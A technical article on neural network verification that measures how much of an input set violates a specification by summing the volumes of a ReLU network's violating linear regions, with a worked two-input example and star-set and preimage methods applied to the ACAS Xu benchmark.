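# Measuring how often a ReLU network violates a specification by adding up the volumes of its violating regions

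## Violating regions and the volume they add up to

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. The statement to prove, called a specification, is that inputs from a given set never produce outputs in a given unsafe set. A verifier takes a network and a specification and determines whether any allowed input violates the specification. If it finds a violation, it usually returns the violating input as a counterexample.

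For ReLU networks we can get a more informative answer by measuring how much of the input set violates the specification. A ReLU network is a neural network whose nonlinear units output max(0, z), so each unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. This makes the network piecewise affine. It divides its input space into polytopes (convex bodies with flat sides, like convex polygons in the plane), and on each polytope it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. The inputs that violate a linear specification therefore also form a finite collection of polytopes, whose volumes we can add up.

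### What a verdict leaves out

If a verifier finds a counterexample for each of two networks, its verdict is "unsafe" for both. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that one network may violate the specification only in a small area around its counterexample while the other has violations all over the input set.

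In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, an earlier paper from the same group, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) checked three small networks against one specification. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. An exact count showed that 20.78% of the input set violated the specification for one network, 55.22% for another and 68.05% for the third. The count assumes a fine grid of inputs. In a continuous input set, any region with positive volume holds infinitely many points, so volume replaces the count.

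The same paper also covers ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance and a standard verification benchmark. One of its specifications requires that, when an intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five outputs. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate it. The exact count did not finish within 24 hours on any of them, so the paper uses a randomised method that returns a range for the violating share with at least 99% confidence. The range is 2.35% to 5.22% for network 2_7 and 0.10% to 2.61% for network 4_9. These ranges are more useful than knowing only that all 34 networks violate the specification, but they are too wide to rank the networks because every range overlaps every other. The highest lower limit among the 34 is 2.35%, and the lowest upper limit is 2.50%.

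*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the share part of the specification. Its running example is a network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots, and the property requires the network to label at least 90% of the first lot's area correctly. An ordinary verifier cannot settle such a property if the network makes any mistake in that lot, because settling it requires measuring how much of the area is labeled correctly.

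### The inequalities of a linear region

The input is h₀ = x. Hidden layer k computes the pre-activations zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where Wₖ is its weight matrix and bₖ its bias vector, and outputs hₖ = max(0, zₖ), with the max applied to each unit separately. The output layer takes weighted sums without applying the max. A unit is on when its pre-activation is strictly positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern records which units are on.

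Now fix one pattern. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For inputs with this pattern, applying the ReLU is the same as multiplying by Dₖ, so nothing nonlinear remains. Every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, zₖ = Aₖx + cₖ, and the coefficients follow layer by layer:

A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁

Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ and cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁

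*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) presents the recursion in essentially this form. Carrying it through the output layer gives the affine function y = Cx + d that the network computes on all inputs with the pattern. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) expands the recursion into closed formulas for that function's coefficients.

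The same coefficients determine where the function applies. A unit's entry of Aₖx + cₖ must be greater than 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off, so each ReLU unit contributes one linear inequality on the input. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) also builds its regions this way. The linear region of the pattern is the set of inputs that satisfy all the units' inequalities and those that define a bounded input set, such as a box.

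The inequalities derived by assuming a pattern hold exactly where the network has that pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove this by induction on the layers in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend on the pattern, so its inequalities hold exactly where its units are in the assumed states. If the states are right up to layer k, the formula for layer k + 1 gives the true pre-activations there, so that layer's inequalities are also exact.

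Most patterns belong to no input, because their inequalities contradict one another. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units, which has 64 conceivable patterns and 22 regions. A trained network of Xu and colleagues, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, has more than a million conceivable patterns but only 91 regions in the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. In another of their networks, a first layer of ten units cuts the square into 20 pieces with straight lines, and a second layer of five units cuts these further, for a total of 41 regions. Each unit in the second layer adds at most one straight line inside any of the 20 pieces, and often none, because its line falls outside the piece. The line can change direction where it crosses from one piece into the next, which is why Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU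 Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use the term "bent hyperplanes".

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. One of their examples, a network with two inputs and six units, has seven activation patterns. Only five of these cover any area, and the function that the network computes has three affine pieces. Hanin and Rolnick prefer to keep the name "linear region" for these larger pieces, which need not be convex. For measuring volume, it is convenient to use one region per activation pattern, because each such region is convex and the pattern gives the inequalities that define it. The total volume is the same under any of the definitions, because merging neighbouring pieces doesn't change their combined volume.

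### Adding the unsafe outputs

Let the unsafe set be a polytope in output space with inequalities Gy ≤ g. (It may also be unbounded, as with "y is at least 0.5".) On a linear region the output is Cx + d, so an input there is unsafe exactly when

GCx ≤ g − Gd

These are again linear inequalities on the input. Adding them to the inequalities that define the linear region gives the violating region, the part of the linear region where the network's output is unsafe. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses this substitution to compute the preimage of an output set, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it.

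A network small enough to do by hand shows the whole procedure. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the input set is the unit square. There are two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

The output is unsafe when y is at least 0.5. Unit h₁ switches on across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and h₂ across the line x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles of area 0.25, one for each pattern.

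| Units on | Linear region | Output there | Unsafe when | Violating area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | never | 0 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.75 | 0.1875 |

When only h₁ is on, the violating region is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), which has base 0.5, height 0.25 and area 0.0625. When only h₂ is on, the region is the mirror image at the bottom of the square, with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). When both are on, the x₂ terms cancel and the condition becomes x₁ ≥ 0.75, so the region is a trapezoid with parallel sides of length 0.5 and 1, width 0.25 and area 0.1875.

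The three areas sum to 0.3125, or 5/16 of the square. Subtraction gives the same total. The three pieces fill the right half of the square except for a trapezoid against that half's left side. The trapezoid also has area 0.1875, so the pieces cover 0.5 − 0.1875 = 0.3125.

Moving the threshold also changes the violating area without changing the verdict. If unsafe means y ≥ t for some t above 0 and up to 1, the same calculation gives a violating area of (1 − t)(3 − t)/4. The verdict is "unsafe" both at t = 0.1, where this area is about 65% of the square, and at t = 0.99, where it is about 0.5%. At t = 1 the verdict is still "unsafe", because every point on the right edge of the square has y = 1, but an edge has no area and the formula gives 0. A measured volume of zero therefore does not prove that a network satisfies its specification.

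In the region where both units are off, the output is constant, as Sudjianto and colleagues observe for any layer that is entirely off, so the region violates the specification either everywhere or nowhere. Three quarters of the square would be unsafe if unsafe meant y > 0, and all of it would be if unsafe meant y ≥ 0. Elsewhere, the choice between a strict and a non-strict threshold only includes or excludes a boundary line, which doesn't change the area.

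### Why the volumes add

Summing the areas is correct only if no area is counted twice. The definitions above guarantee this, because each input has exactly one activation pattern and so lies in exactly one region. Stargalla and colleagues note that the regions are disjoint and together cover the whole space.

Software usually works with closed polytopes, though, in which "greater than 0" becomes "at least 0". Vincent and Schwager justify the change by noting that the pre-activation is zero on the boundary, so the unit outputs zero whichever state we assign to it. Closed regions do share points, but their overlap has no volume. In the first layer where two patterns differ, some unit is on in one pattern and off in the other. The patterns agree on all earlier layers, so this unit's pre-activation is the same affine function of x in both regions. One region requires it to be at least 0 and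 the other at most 0, so it equals 0 at every shared point. The overlap therefore lies in a hyperplane, which has zero volume. Adding the volumes of overlapping sets normally requires inclusion-exclusion, which subtracts every pairwise overlap, adds back every triple overlap and so on, but here all those corrections are zero.

The argument fails in one case, when the affine function is zero everywhere in the region, because setting it equal to 0 then excludes no points. Stargalla and colleagues give an example in which a second-layer unit with no bias receives input from a single first-layer unit. Wherever the first-layer unit is off, the second-layer unit's pre-activation is zero. Under the strict rule, the second-layer unit is off there and there is one region. With closed inequalities, "on" and "off" are both feasible over the same full-sized wedge of input space, so a program that summed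 over all feasible patterns would count the wedge twice. This will rarely happen in trained networks with nonzero biases, but software that tests patterns one by one needs a rule for it.

### Violation fraction and violation probability

Let X be the allowed input set, with positive volume, and let V₁ to Vₘ be the violating regions inside it. The violation fraction is

(vol V₁ + vol V₂ + … + vol Vₘ) / vol X

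In the example, the share of inputs that violate the property is 5/16. Marzari and colleagues call this share the violation rate, and Zhang and colleagues use its complement, the share that satisfies the property.

The violation fraction treats all parts of the input set as equally likely, and real inputs seldom are. Given an input distribution with density p, the violation probability is the mass that the distribution places on the violating regions:

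∫ p(x) dx over V₁ + ∫ p(x) dx over V₂ + … + ∫ p(x) dx over Vₘ

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) pose the problem for general input distributions in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. They note that it reduces to computing the violation rate when the distribution is uniform. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe, which is one minus the probability of a violation.

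The violation probability can differ greatly from the violation fraction. If the example network's inputs have density 2x₁, which makes large values of x₁ more common, each of the two small triangles has mass 0.09375 and the trapezoid has mass 1/3. The violation probability is then 25/48, about 52%, while the violation fraction for the same network and unsafe set is 31%.

When the regions are closed, adding their probabilities can overcount if the inputs have no density. Suppose x₁ always equals x₂, with the probability spread uniformly along that diagonal of the square. This distribution has no density over the square. The output is unsafe when x₁ is at least 0.75, which has probability 0.25. But the diagonal is the border between the region with only h₁ on and the region with both units on, so both closed regions contain the unsafe stretch, and adding their probabilities gives 0.5. For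 inputs like these, one has to keep the strict inequalities or describe the inputs by a single variable.

### When the unsafe set is a union

The unsafe set can cause double counting within a single linear region, although distinct linear regions do not cause it. Specifications often describe a safe set that is a polytope, such as "y₁ is the largest of four scores". The unsafe set is then the union of three half-spaces in output space, y₂ > y₁, y₃ > y₁ and y₄ > y₁, which overlap wherever two of the other scores exceed y₁. Within one linear region, these half-spaces produce up to three polytopes, whose overlaps can have positive volume.

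Suppose the example is changed so that the network outputs h₁ and h₂ separately, and an input is unsafe when either is at least 0.25. The inputs with h₁ ≥ 0.25 form a triangle of area 0.28125, and so do the inputs with h₂ ≥ 0.25. The two areas add up to 0.5625, but this counts the triangles' overlap twice. The overlap has area 0.0625 and lies inside the region where both units are on, so the true violating area is 0.5.

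Inclusion-exclusion corrects the sum but requires up to 2ᵏ − 1 volumes in each linear region when the union has k members. When the safe set is a single polytope, it takes less computation to measure the safe part of each region and subtract the total from the volume of the input set. In the example, the safe part is where both outputs stay below 0.25, and its area comes out to 0.5, the correct value.

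Another remedy is to build the whole condition into the network. For a requirement that y₁ be less than y₂, Marzari and colleagues add an output unit that computes y₂ − y₁, so the property depends only on the sign of that unit's output. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the same step for general output requirements, using one extra layer to reduce them to a single margin. Boetius and colleagues allow min and max in the functions that combine output conditions. Max can express a union, because an output is unsafe if the largest of the k unsafety margins is at least 0. Since max(a, b) equals a + max(0, b − a), taking the larger of two margins needs only one more ReLU unit. The new unit splits each linear region according to which margin is larger, and the pieces no longer overlap. In the example, it splits the region where both units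 are on at the line x₂ = 0.5, giving two violating pieces of area 0.109375 each. The regions with only one unit on contribute 0.140625 each, and the four pieces sum to 0.5.

### Why input space

Exact reachability methods often compute the set of possible outputs. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra, so one could also measure what share of the output set's volume is unsafe. That share can differ from the share of inputs that violate the specification. In the two-input example, the possible outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the upper half of that interval is unsafe, but only 5/16 of the inputs produce unsafe outputs.

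Volumes in output space give the wrong proportion of inputs because the network stretches some regions and flattens others. Where C is a square invertible matrix, it multiplies volume by the absolute value of its determinant, so a region on which the network is steep takes up more of the output space than its share of the inputs. Where C is singular, the region's image has zero volume, however large the region is. In the example, a quarter of the square maps to the single point y = 0, while each of the other three regions covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so their images overlap and their lengths cannot be added. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods which approximate the set of outputs cannot verify a property about proportions of inputs. Working in input space is also computationally simpler. Vincent and Schwager need polyhedral projection to obtain the inequalities of an image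 when C is not invertible, but they can obtain those of a preimage for any C by substituting Cx + d for y.

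## Star-set enumeration of the ACAS Xu networks

Exact reachability computes a network's possible outputs without over-approximation by following every feasible activation pattern. The ACAS Xu networks are a good first target because they have only five inputs. Developers built the tools in this section to decide whether a network meets a specification, but the sets the tools keep in memory also describe the violating regions, so a volume sum can start from them.

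### The benchmark and three of its properties

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, describes the networks and defines ten properties for them. An unmanned aircraft chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original system looked up a score for each advisory in a table of more than 2 GB. The 45 networks that replace this table take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Network 2_7, for example, is for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a time of 60 seconds.

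The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is the best one.

| | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | distant and much slower | directly ahead, approaching | directly ahead, moving away more slowly |
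| Distance (feet) | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | any | at least 3.10 | 0 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | at least 1,000 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 700 to 800 |
| Unsafe if "clear of conflict" has | the highest score | the lowest score | the lowest score |

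Each of these unsafe sets is a single polytope, defined by four inequalities that compare the score for "clear of conflict" with the other four scores. This avoids the double counting that a union of unsafe sets can cause.

The violation fraction for each of these properties is measured over a small part of the input space. Over the networks' full range, the distance goes up to 60,760 feet, the plane's own speed runs from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200. Property 2's input box takes up only about 0.02% of that space. Property 4 fixes the heading at 0, so its input set has no five-dimensional volume, and volume has to be measured in the other four inputs instead.

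*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) checked properties 2, 3 and 4 on all 45 networks. Only networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 violate properties 3 and 4, whose original definitions exclude those three networks. Property 2 is more interesting to measure because 39 networks violate it. It was written for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". Of the 39 violating networks, 34 are in this group, the same number for which Marzari and colleagues estimated violation rates. *Reluplex* had reported 35 and noted that these violations were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A large violation fraction for property 2 therefore does not by itself indicate danger.

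### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre a, a matrix B whose columns are basis vectors, and linear constraints Pα ≤ q on the coefficients α. These constraints are called the predicate. The star contains the points

{ a + Bα : Pα ≤ q }

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) shows that any bounded polytope can be written as a star set. The simplest way, which Bak and colleagues use for the input set, is to set the centre to zero, make B the identity matrix, and use the polytope's inequalities as the predicate. For a box, we can also put the centre at the midpoint, place the half-widths on the diagonal of B, and let each coefficient range from −1 to 1.

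Two operations are enough to follow a ReLU network. Applying weights W and biases b changes the centre to Wa + b and the basis matrix to WB, but leaves the predicate alone. Intersecting the star with a half-space hx ≤ r leaves the centre and basis alone and adds one row to the predicate:

(hB)α ≤ r − ha

Intersecting with a half-space is as easy for a polytope stored directly by its inequalities (its H-representation) as for a star set, but applying a general affine map is harder. Bak and colleagues explain that the map requires converting between inequalities and vertices, which is slow.

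### Splitting stars layer by layer

The exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues follows the input set through the network one layer at a time:

1. Write the input set as a star.
2. Apply the layer's weights and biases. Row i of the new centre and basis matrix gives the pre-activation of unit i as an affine function of the coefficients, zᵢ = aᵢ + Bᵢα.
3. Find the range of each zᵢ by solving two linear programs, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. A linear program optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, here the predicate.
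4. If the minimum is at least 0, leave the star unchanged. If the maximum is at most 0, set row i of the centre and basis matrix to zero. If zᵢ can have either sign, split the star into two copies. One copy gets the extra constraint zᵢ ≥ 0. The other gets zᵢ ≤ 0, and its row i becomes zero.
5. Repeat step 4 for every unit in the layer, then continue with the next layer.
6. Add the inequalities of the unsafe set to each output star, and use a linear program to check whether any coefficients satisfy the enlarged predicate.

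Step 4 of VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, the documentation for these authors' software, sets a column of the basis matrix to zero. It should set a row to zero, as the 2019 paper does. A column holds the effect of one coefficient on every unit, so zeroing it would change units not involved in the split.

A network with N units can produce up to 2ᴺ output stars, but real networks produce far fewer. The algorithm as printed computes the ranges only once per layer, so it may split a star on a unit whose sign an earlier split in that layer already fixed. One of the two pieces is empty or has zero volume, so the split takes extra time but doesn't change the sum of the volumes.

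Deciding splits by range also avoids counting a region twice when a unit's pre-activation is zero throughout it. The minimum is then 0, so the star is not split. The slowest version that Bak and colleagues tested instead checks whether zᵢ ≤ 0 and zᵢ ≥ 0 are each feasible. Both inequalities include zero, so this version would produce two full-sized copies of the star. The extra copy would not change the verdict, but a volume sum would count the region twice.

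### From an output star back to the input polytope

Each coefficient vector α represents the same input throughout the network. Let the input star have centre a₀ and basis matrix B₀, so that α represents the input x = a₀ + B₀α. Suppose that a + Bα gives the correct unit values for this input at some stage. An affine map acts on those values exactly as the layer does, a split only restricts which α are allowed, and zeroing a row gives the correct output for a unit that is off. The updated a + Bα is therefore correct at the next stage and, by induction, at the output.

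An output star thus gives the network's output as y = a + Bα for the input x = a₀ + B₀α. If the unsafe set is Gy ≤ g, the violating coefficients are those that satisfy

Pα ≤ q and GBα ≤ g − Ga

To get the violating inputs, we use these constraints as the predicate of a star with the original centre a₀ and basis B₀. Tran and colleagues prove that the union of these stars over all output stars contains every violating input and nothing else. If B₀ is square and invertible, the volume of each violating region is

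|det B₀| × vol { α : Pα ≤ q, GBα ≤ g − Ga }

The determinant of B₀ is 1 if B₀ is the identity, and the product of the half-widths if B₀ is a diagonal matrix of half-widths. It cancels in the violation fraction because the volume of the whole input set contains the same factor.

The two-unit example from the previous section shows how this works. Its input set is the unit square, so take the centre (0.5, 0.5) and half-widths of 0.5, which gives a determinant of 0.25. In the coefficients, the pre-activations are

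z₁ = 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ and z₂ = 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂

Both range from −1 to 1, so the algorithm splits on both and produces four stars. In the star where both units are on, the output is z₁ + z₂ = α₁, which is unsafe when α₁ ≥ 0.5. The violating coefficients form a trapezoid of area 0.75, and multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.1875, the area found before. In each star with one unit on, the violating coefficients have area 0.25. The total violating area is 1.25 out of a possible 4, which is again 5/16.

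When both units are off, the star's output set is a single point, but its predicate still describes a full triangle of inputs, so a volume sum should use the predicates, not the output sets.

For an ACAS Xu network, each violating polytope has five coefficients and at most 314 inequalities: ten for the input box, 300 for the units and four for the unsafe set. Units whose sign is already decided add no inequalities, so the actual number is usually smaller.

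The recovery works only for the exact algorithm. Tran and colleagues also give an over-approximate version, which avoids splitting by adding a coefficient for each undecided unit. Its predicate is a polytope in a larger space, and projecting it onto the original coefficients gives a set that contains the violating inputs but may also contain safe ones.

### NNV against Reluplex

Tran and colleagues implemented the method in NNV, a MATLAB tool, and timed it on 17 combinations of network and property. It was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex and more than 70 times faster than an earlier method based on ordinary polyhedra. The comparison with Reluplex depends heavily on hardware, since NNV used 90 processor cores and Reluplex does not run in parallel. On network 2_8 with property 3, NNV took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. *Verification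 of piecewise deep neural networks* (2021), a later journal version, reports speeds 20 to 1,400 times those of Reluplex.

The paper lists all 17 combinations as safe. Five of them concern property 2 on networks where Bak and colleagues found violations, so either the two papers tested different statements or one of the tables is wrong. The times are still useful, but those five verdicts aren't a reliable check on a volume calculation.

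Tran and colleagues recovered one complete set of violating inputs. They invented a property that network 2_8 violates on property 3's input box. An output is unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" is at most 15.09. Of the network's 421 output stars, 60 reach this unsafe set, and building the corresponding input stars took about one second. A volume sum for this property would have 60 terms. Computing the output stars took about 95% of the time in the main experiments, but they can be reused for any other unsafe set on the same inputs, so finding the violating regions again after moving a threshold takes little time.

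### Solving fewer linear programs

Most of the work in the basic algorithm goes into finding ranges. Bak and colleagues wrote a new implementation, nnenum, and looked for ways to determine a unit's sign with fewer linear programs. They report running times but not the number of linear programs solved.

Their first optimization carries one concrete point along with each star. If zᵢ is positive at that point, its maximum over the star must be positive too, so they only need to compute the minimum, which takes one linear program instead of two.

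A second way to reduce computation is to keep a zonotope, which is an affine image of a box, alongside each star. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a zonotope are simple sums, so no linear program is needed. A zonotope cut by a half-space is generally no longer a zonotope, so nnenum ignores the cuts and keeps a larger zonotope that contains the star. If zᵢ has only one sign on the zonotope, the same is true on the star. Otherwise, nnenum uses linear programming.

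The zonotope gets less useful as cuts accumulate, so nnenum shrinks its underlying box after each split. Finding the smallest box takes two linear programs per input. Another method uses only the newest constraint and needs no linear programs. It was less precise but faster overall.

Network 1_1 with property 2 is a good test of these changes for our purposes because the network satisfies the property, so nnenum has to go through every path. Each row of the table changes or adds to the version in the row above.

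| Version | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Test both signs on copies of the star | over 600 |
| Compute the minimum and maximum | 404 |
| Carry a concrete point | 159 |
| Add a zonotope | 165 |
| Compute ranges for a whole layer at once | 128 |
| Shrink the zonotope's box after each split | 46 |
| Run on 12 threads | 10 |

The zonotope helped here only once nnenum began to shrink it. On property 3 with the same network, the zonotope cut the time from 116 to 80 seconds even when nnenum didn't shrink it.

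With all the changes, nnenum solved each of the 180 combinations of 45 networks and properties 1 to 4 in under ten minutes on a laptop. For network 4_2 with property 2, it followed 484,555 paths, in 655 seconds on one thread and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. In an earlier evaluation, every tool had run out of time or memory on this case. NNV and nnenum both count 338,600 paths for property 9 on network 3_3, which is some evidence that neither misses regions.

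### Why a verdict takes less work

A verifier can stop at the first violation, so search order makes a large difference to its running time. Bak and colleagues compared breadth-first search, which takes all stars through one layer before starting the next, with depth-first search, which takes one star to the output as soon as possible. With a limit of ten minutes per case, breadth-first search solved about 90 of the 180 cases and depth-first search about 120. The gain came mainly from networks with violations, and the two took similar times on safe networks. A volume sum requires finding every violation, so it would gain little speed from depth-first search, though it would still need less memory.

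The published times also let us estimate how much time early stopping saves. Property 1 has the same input box as property 2 but requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500. All 45 networks satisfy property 1, so nnenum never stops early when checking it. Its time for property 1 is therefore a good estimate of how long a full enumeration would take for property 2.

| Network | Property 2: time to verdict (seconds) | Property 1: every path (seconds) |
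|---|---|---|
| 2_2 (violates property 2) | 0.8 | 119 |
| 2_9 (violates property 2) | 2 | 271 |
| 4_6 (violates property 2) | 2 | 408 |
| 5_3 (violates property 2) | 24 | 32 |
| 1_1 (satisfies both) | 10 | 10 |
| 4_2 (satisfies both) | 125 | 124 |

When a network satisfies both properties, full enumeration takes about as long as reaching a verdict, as expected if nnenum follows the same paths. But it can take more than 100 times as long when the network violates property 2. Across all 45 networks, full enumeration takes between 10 and 408 seconds on 12 threads, not including the volume computation. It may be impractical for larger input sets. For property 7, which covers the whole input space, nnenum went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found the first violation.

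Some shortcuts remain valid for a volume sum. If an over-approximation of a star's possible outputs misses the unsafe set, the star contributes zero and needs no further splitting. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, where they need every unsafe input region to retrain the network on examples from it. Filtering out safe sets early made their search five times faster and halved its memory use compared with purely exact analysis. By the same reasoning, if the over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set, one can add the star's whole volume without splitting it again.

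### Carrying the vertices along

A star's predicate is a list of inequalities, but many volume algorithms need vertices. Several exact methods keep the vertices throughout. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) stores each polytope with its face lattice, which records which vertices, edges and higher-dimensional faces lie in which others. The method also stores the piece of the input set that produces each polytope, so it can map unsafe outputs back to inputs, and it can run in parallel.

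A more compact record is the facet-vertex incidence matrix, which Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*. It has a row for each facet (a face of the highest dimension, like a side of a cube) and a column for each vertex. An entry is 1 if the facet contains the vertex and 0 if not. A cube has a 6 × 8 matrix with four ones in each row. An affine map moves the vertices but leaves the matrix unchanged.

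An affine function on a polytope reaches its minimum and maximum at vertices, so evaluating zᵢ at every vertex and taking the smallest and largest values gives the unit's range without linear programming. If these two values have opposite signs, the hyperplane zᵢ = 0 cuts every edge where zᵢ has opposite signs at the two ends, and each cut gives a new vertex. The matrix also identifies the edges, since two vertices share an edge exactly when no other vertex lies on all the facets that contain them both.

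In the two-unit example, the region with both units on is a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the output is 0, 1 and 1 respectively. The threshold 0.5 cuts two edges at their midpoints, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). These midpoints and the two unsafe corners form the violating trapezoid. A diagonal divides it into triangles of area 0.125 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.1875. In five dimensions, the pieces are simplices (the higher-dimensional counterpart of triangles), and one determinant gives the volume of each. A star-based method would first have to find the vertices from the inequalities, or use a volume algorithm that doesn't need the vertices.

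But the number of vertices can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. A five-dimensional box can be described by 32 vertices or ten inequalities. For the 784-input image classifiers that Tran and colleagues also tested, a box has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices but needs only 1,568 inequalities. Vertices work well on ACAS Xu. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) report in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* that their exact method, which also takes polytopes described by vertices, outperformed earlier methods on this benchmark, especially other reachability methods.

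### Exact analysis in NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which keeps the exact star method and adds support for graph networks, video classifiers and uncertain weights. On 20 instances of property 3, the exact method verified eight, found violations in three and reached the 15-minute limit on nine. On 20 instances of property 4, it verified nine, found violations in three and timed out on eight. The over-approximate method took less than a second per instance on average. It verified ten instances of property 3 and left seven undecided, and it verified nine instances of property 4 and left eight undecided.

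In the tests of Bak and colleagues, the older version of NNV finished properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks within ten minutes each, and nnenum needed at most 12 seconds. These timeouts therefore don't mean that the regions are too numerous to list. They also don't show that NNV has become slower, because the two sets of tests used different machines and settings.

Two other NNV3 features use sampled inputs rather than region volumes. The "Verified Fairness" score is the proportion of sampled inputs around which the tool can certify fair treatment. The probabilistic mode draws random inputs and gives a statistical guarantee about where outputs fall, without listing regions. To obtain a violation fraction from NNV3, a user would run the exact method, add the unsafe constraints to each output star's predicate, and pass the resulting polytopes to a separate volume program.

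## Enumeration by activation pattern: exact preimages, facet crossing and tree search

An activation pattern determines the inequalities that define its linear region, so a program can list the regions by searching over patterns instead of propagating stars through the network. Most patterns match no input, though, and a search's running time depends largely on how many of these empty patterns it tries. A search that works backwards from the unsafe set tries a great many. Hyperlyve, a tool from 2026, tries few because it moves from a known region to its neighbours, and it listed more than six million regions in 16 minutes.

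### Working backwards from the unsafe set

In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret compute the preimage one layer at a time, starting from the output. Suppose they have reached the polyhedron Gu ≤ g (a polyhedron is a polytope that may be unbounded), where u = Wh + b is the output of an affine map. Substituting for u gives GWh ≤ g − Gb, which is also a single polyhedron.

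ReLU layers are where the sets multiply. A layer with n units has 2ⁿ on-off combinations. For each combination, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on. The pre-activations z that lead into the set Gh ≤ g are those with

GDz ≤ g, zᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit that is on, and zᵢ ≤ 0 for each unit that is off

The preimage through the layer is the union of these polyhedra. Since the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, the program can compute each polyhedron's preimage through the preceding layer separately. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, gives an example in which four polytopes become 16 on the way back to the input layer.

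In the two-input example, the unsafe set y ≥ 0.5 first becomes h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5. With both units off, this becomes 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false, so the program can drop that combination at once. With only h₁ on, the conditions are z₁ ≥ 0.5 and z₂ ≤ 0, or x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and x₁ ≤ x₂ in terms of the inputs. These describe an infinite wedge, which the inequalities of the unit square cut down to the triangle of area 0.0625. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, note that preimages under ReLU networks are generally unbounded, so a volume sum always has to include the input set's inequalities.

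The method misses nothing, because it goes through all 2ⁿ combinations and every step is an exact equality between sets. It needs no assumption about how the hyperplanes are arranged. Checking whether a polyhedron is empty takes one linear program. Skipping this check would not change the total volume, but the method would then carry the empty sets back through every earlier layer.

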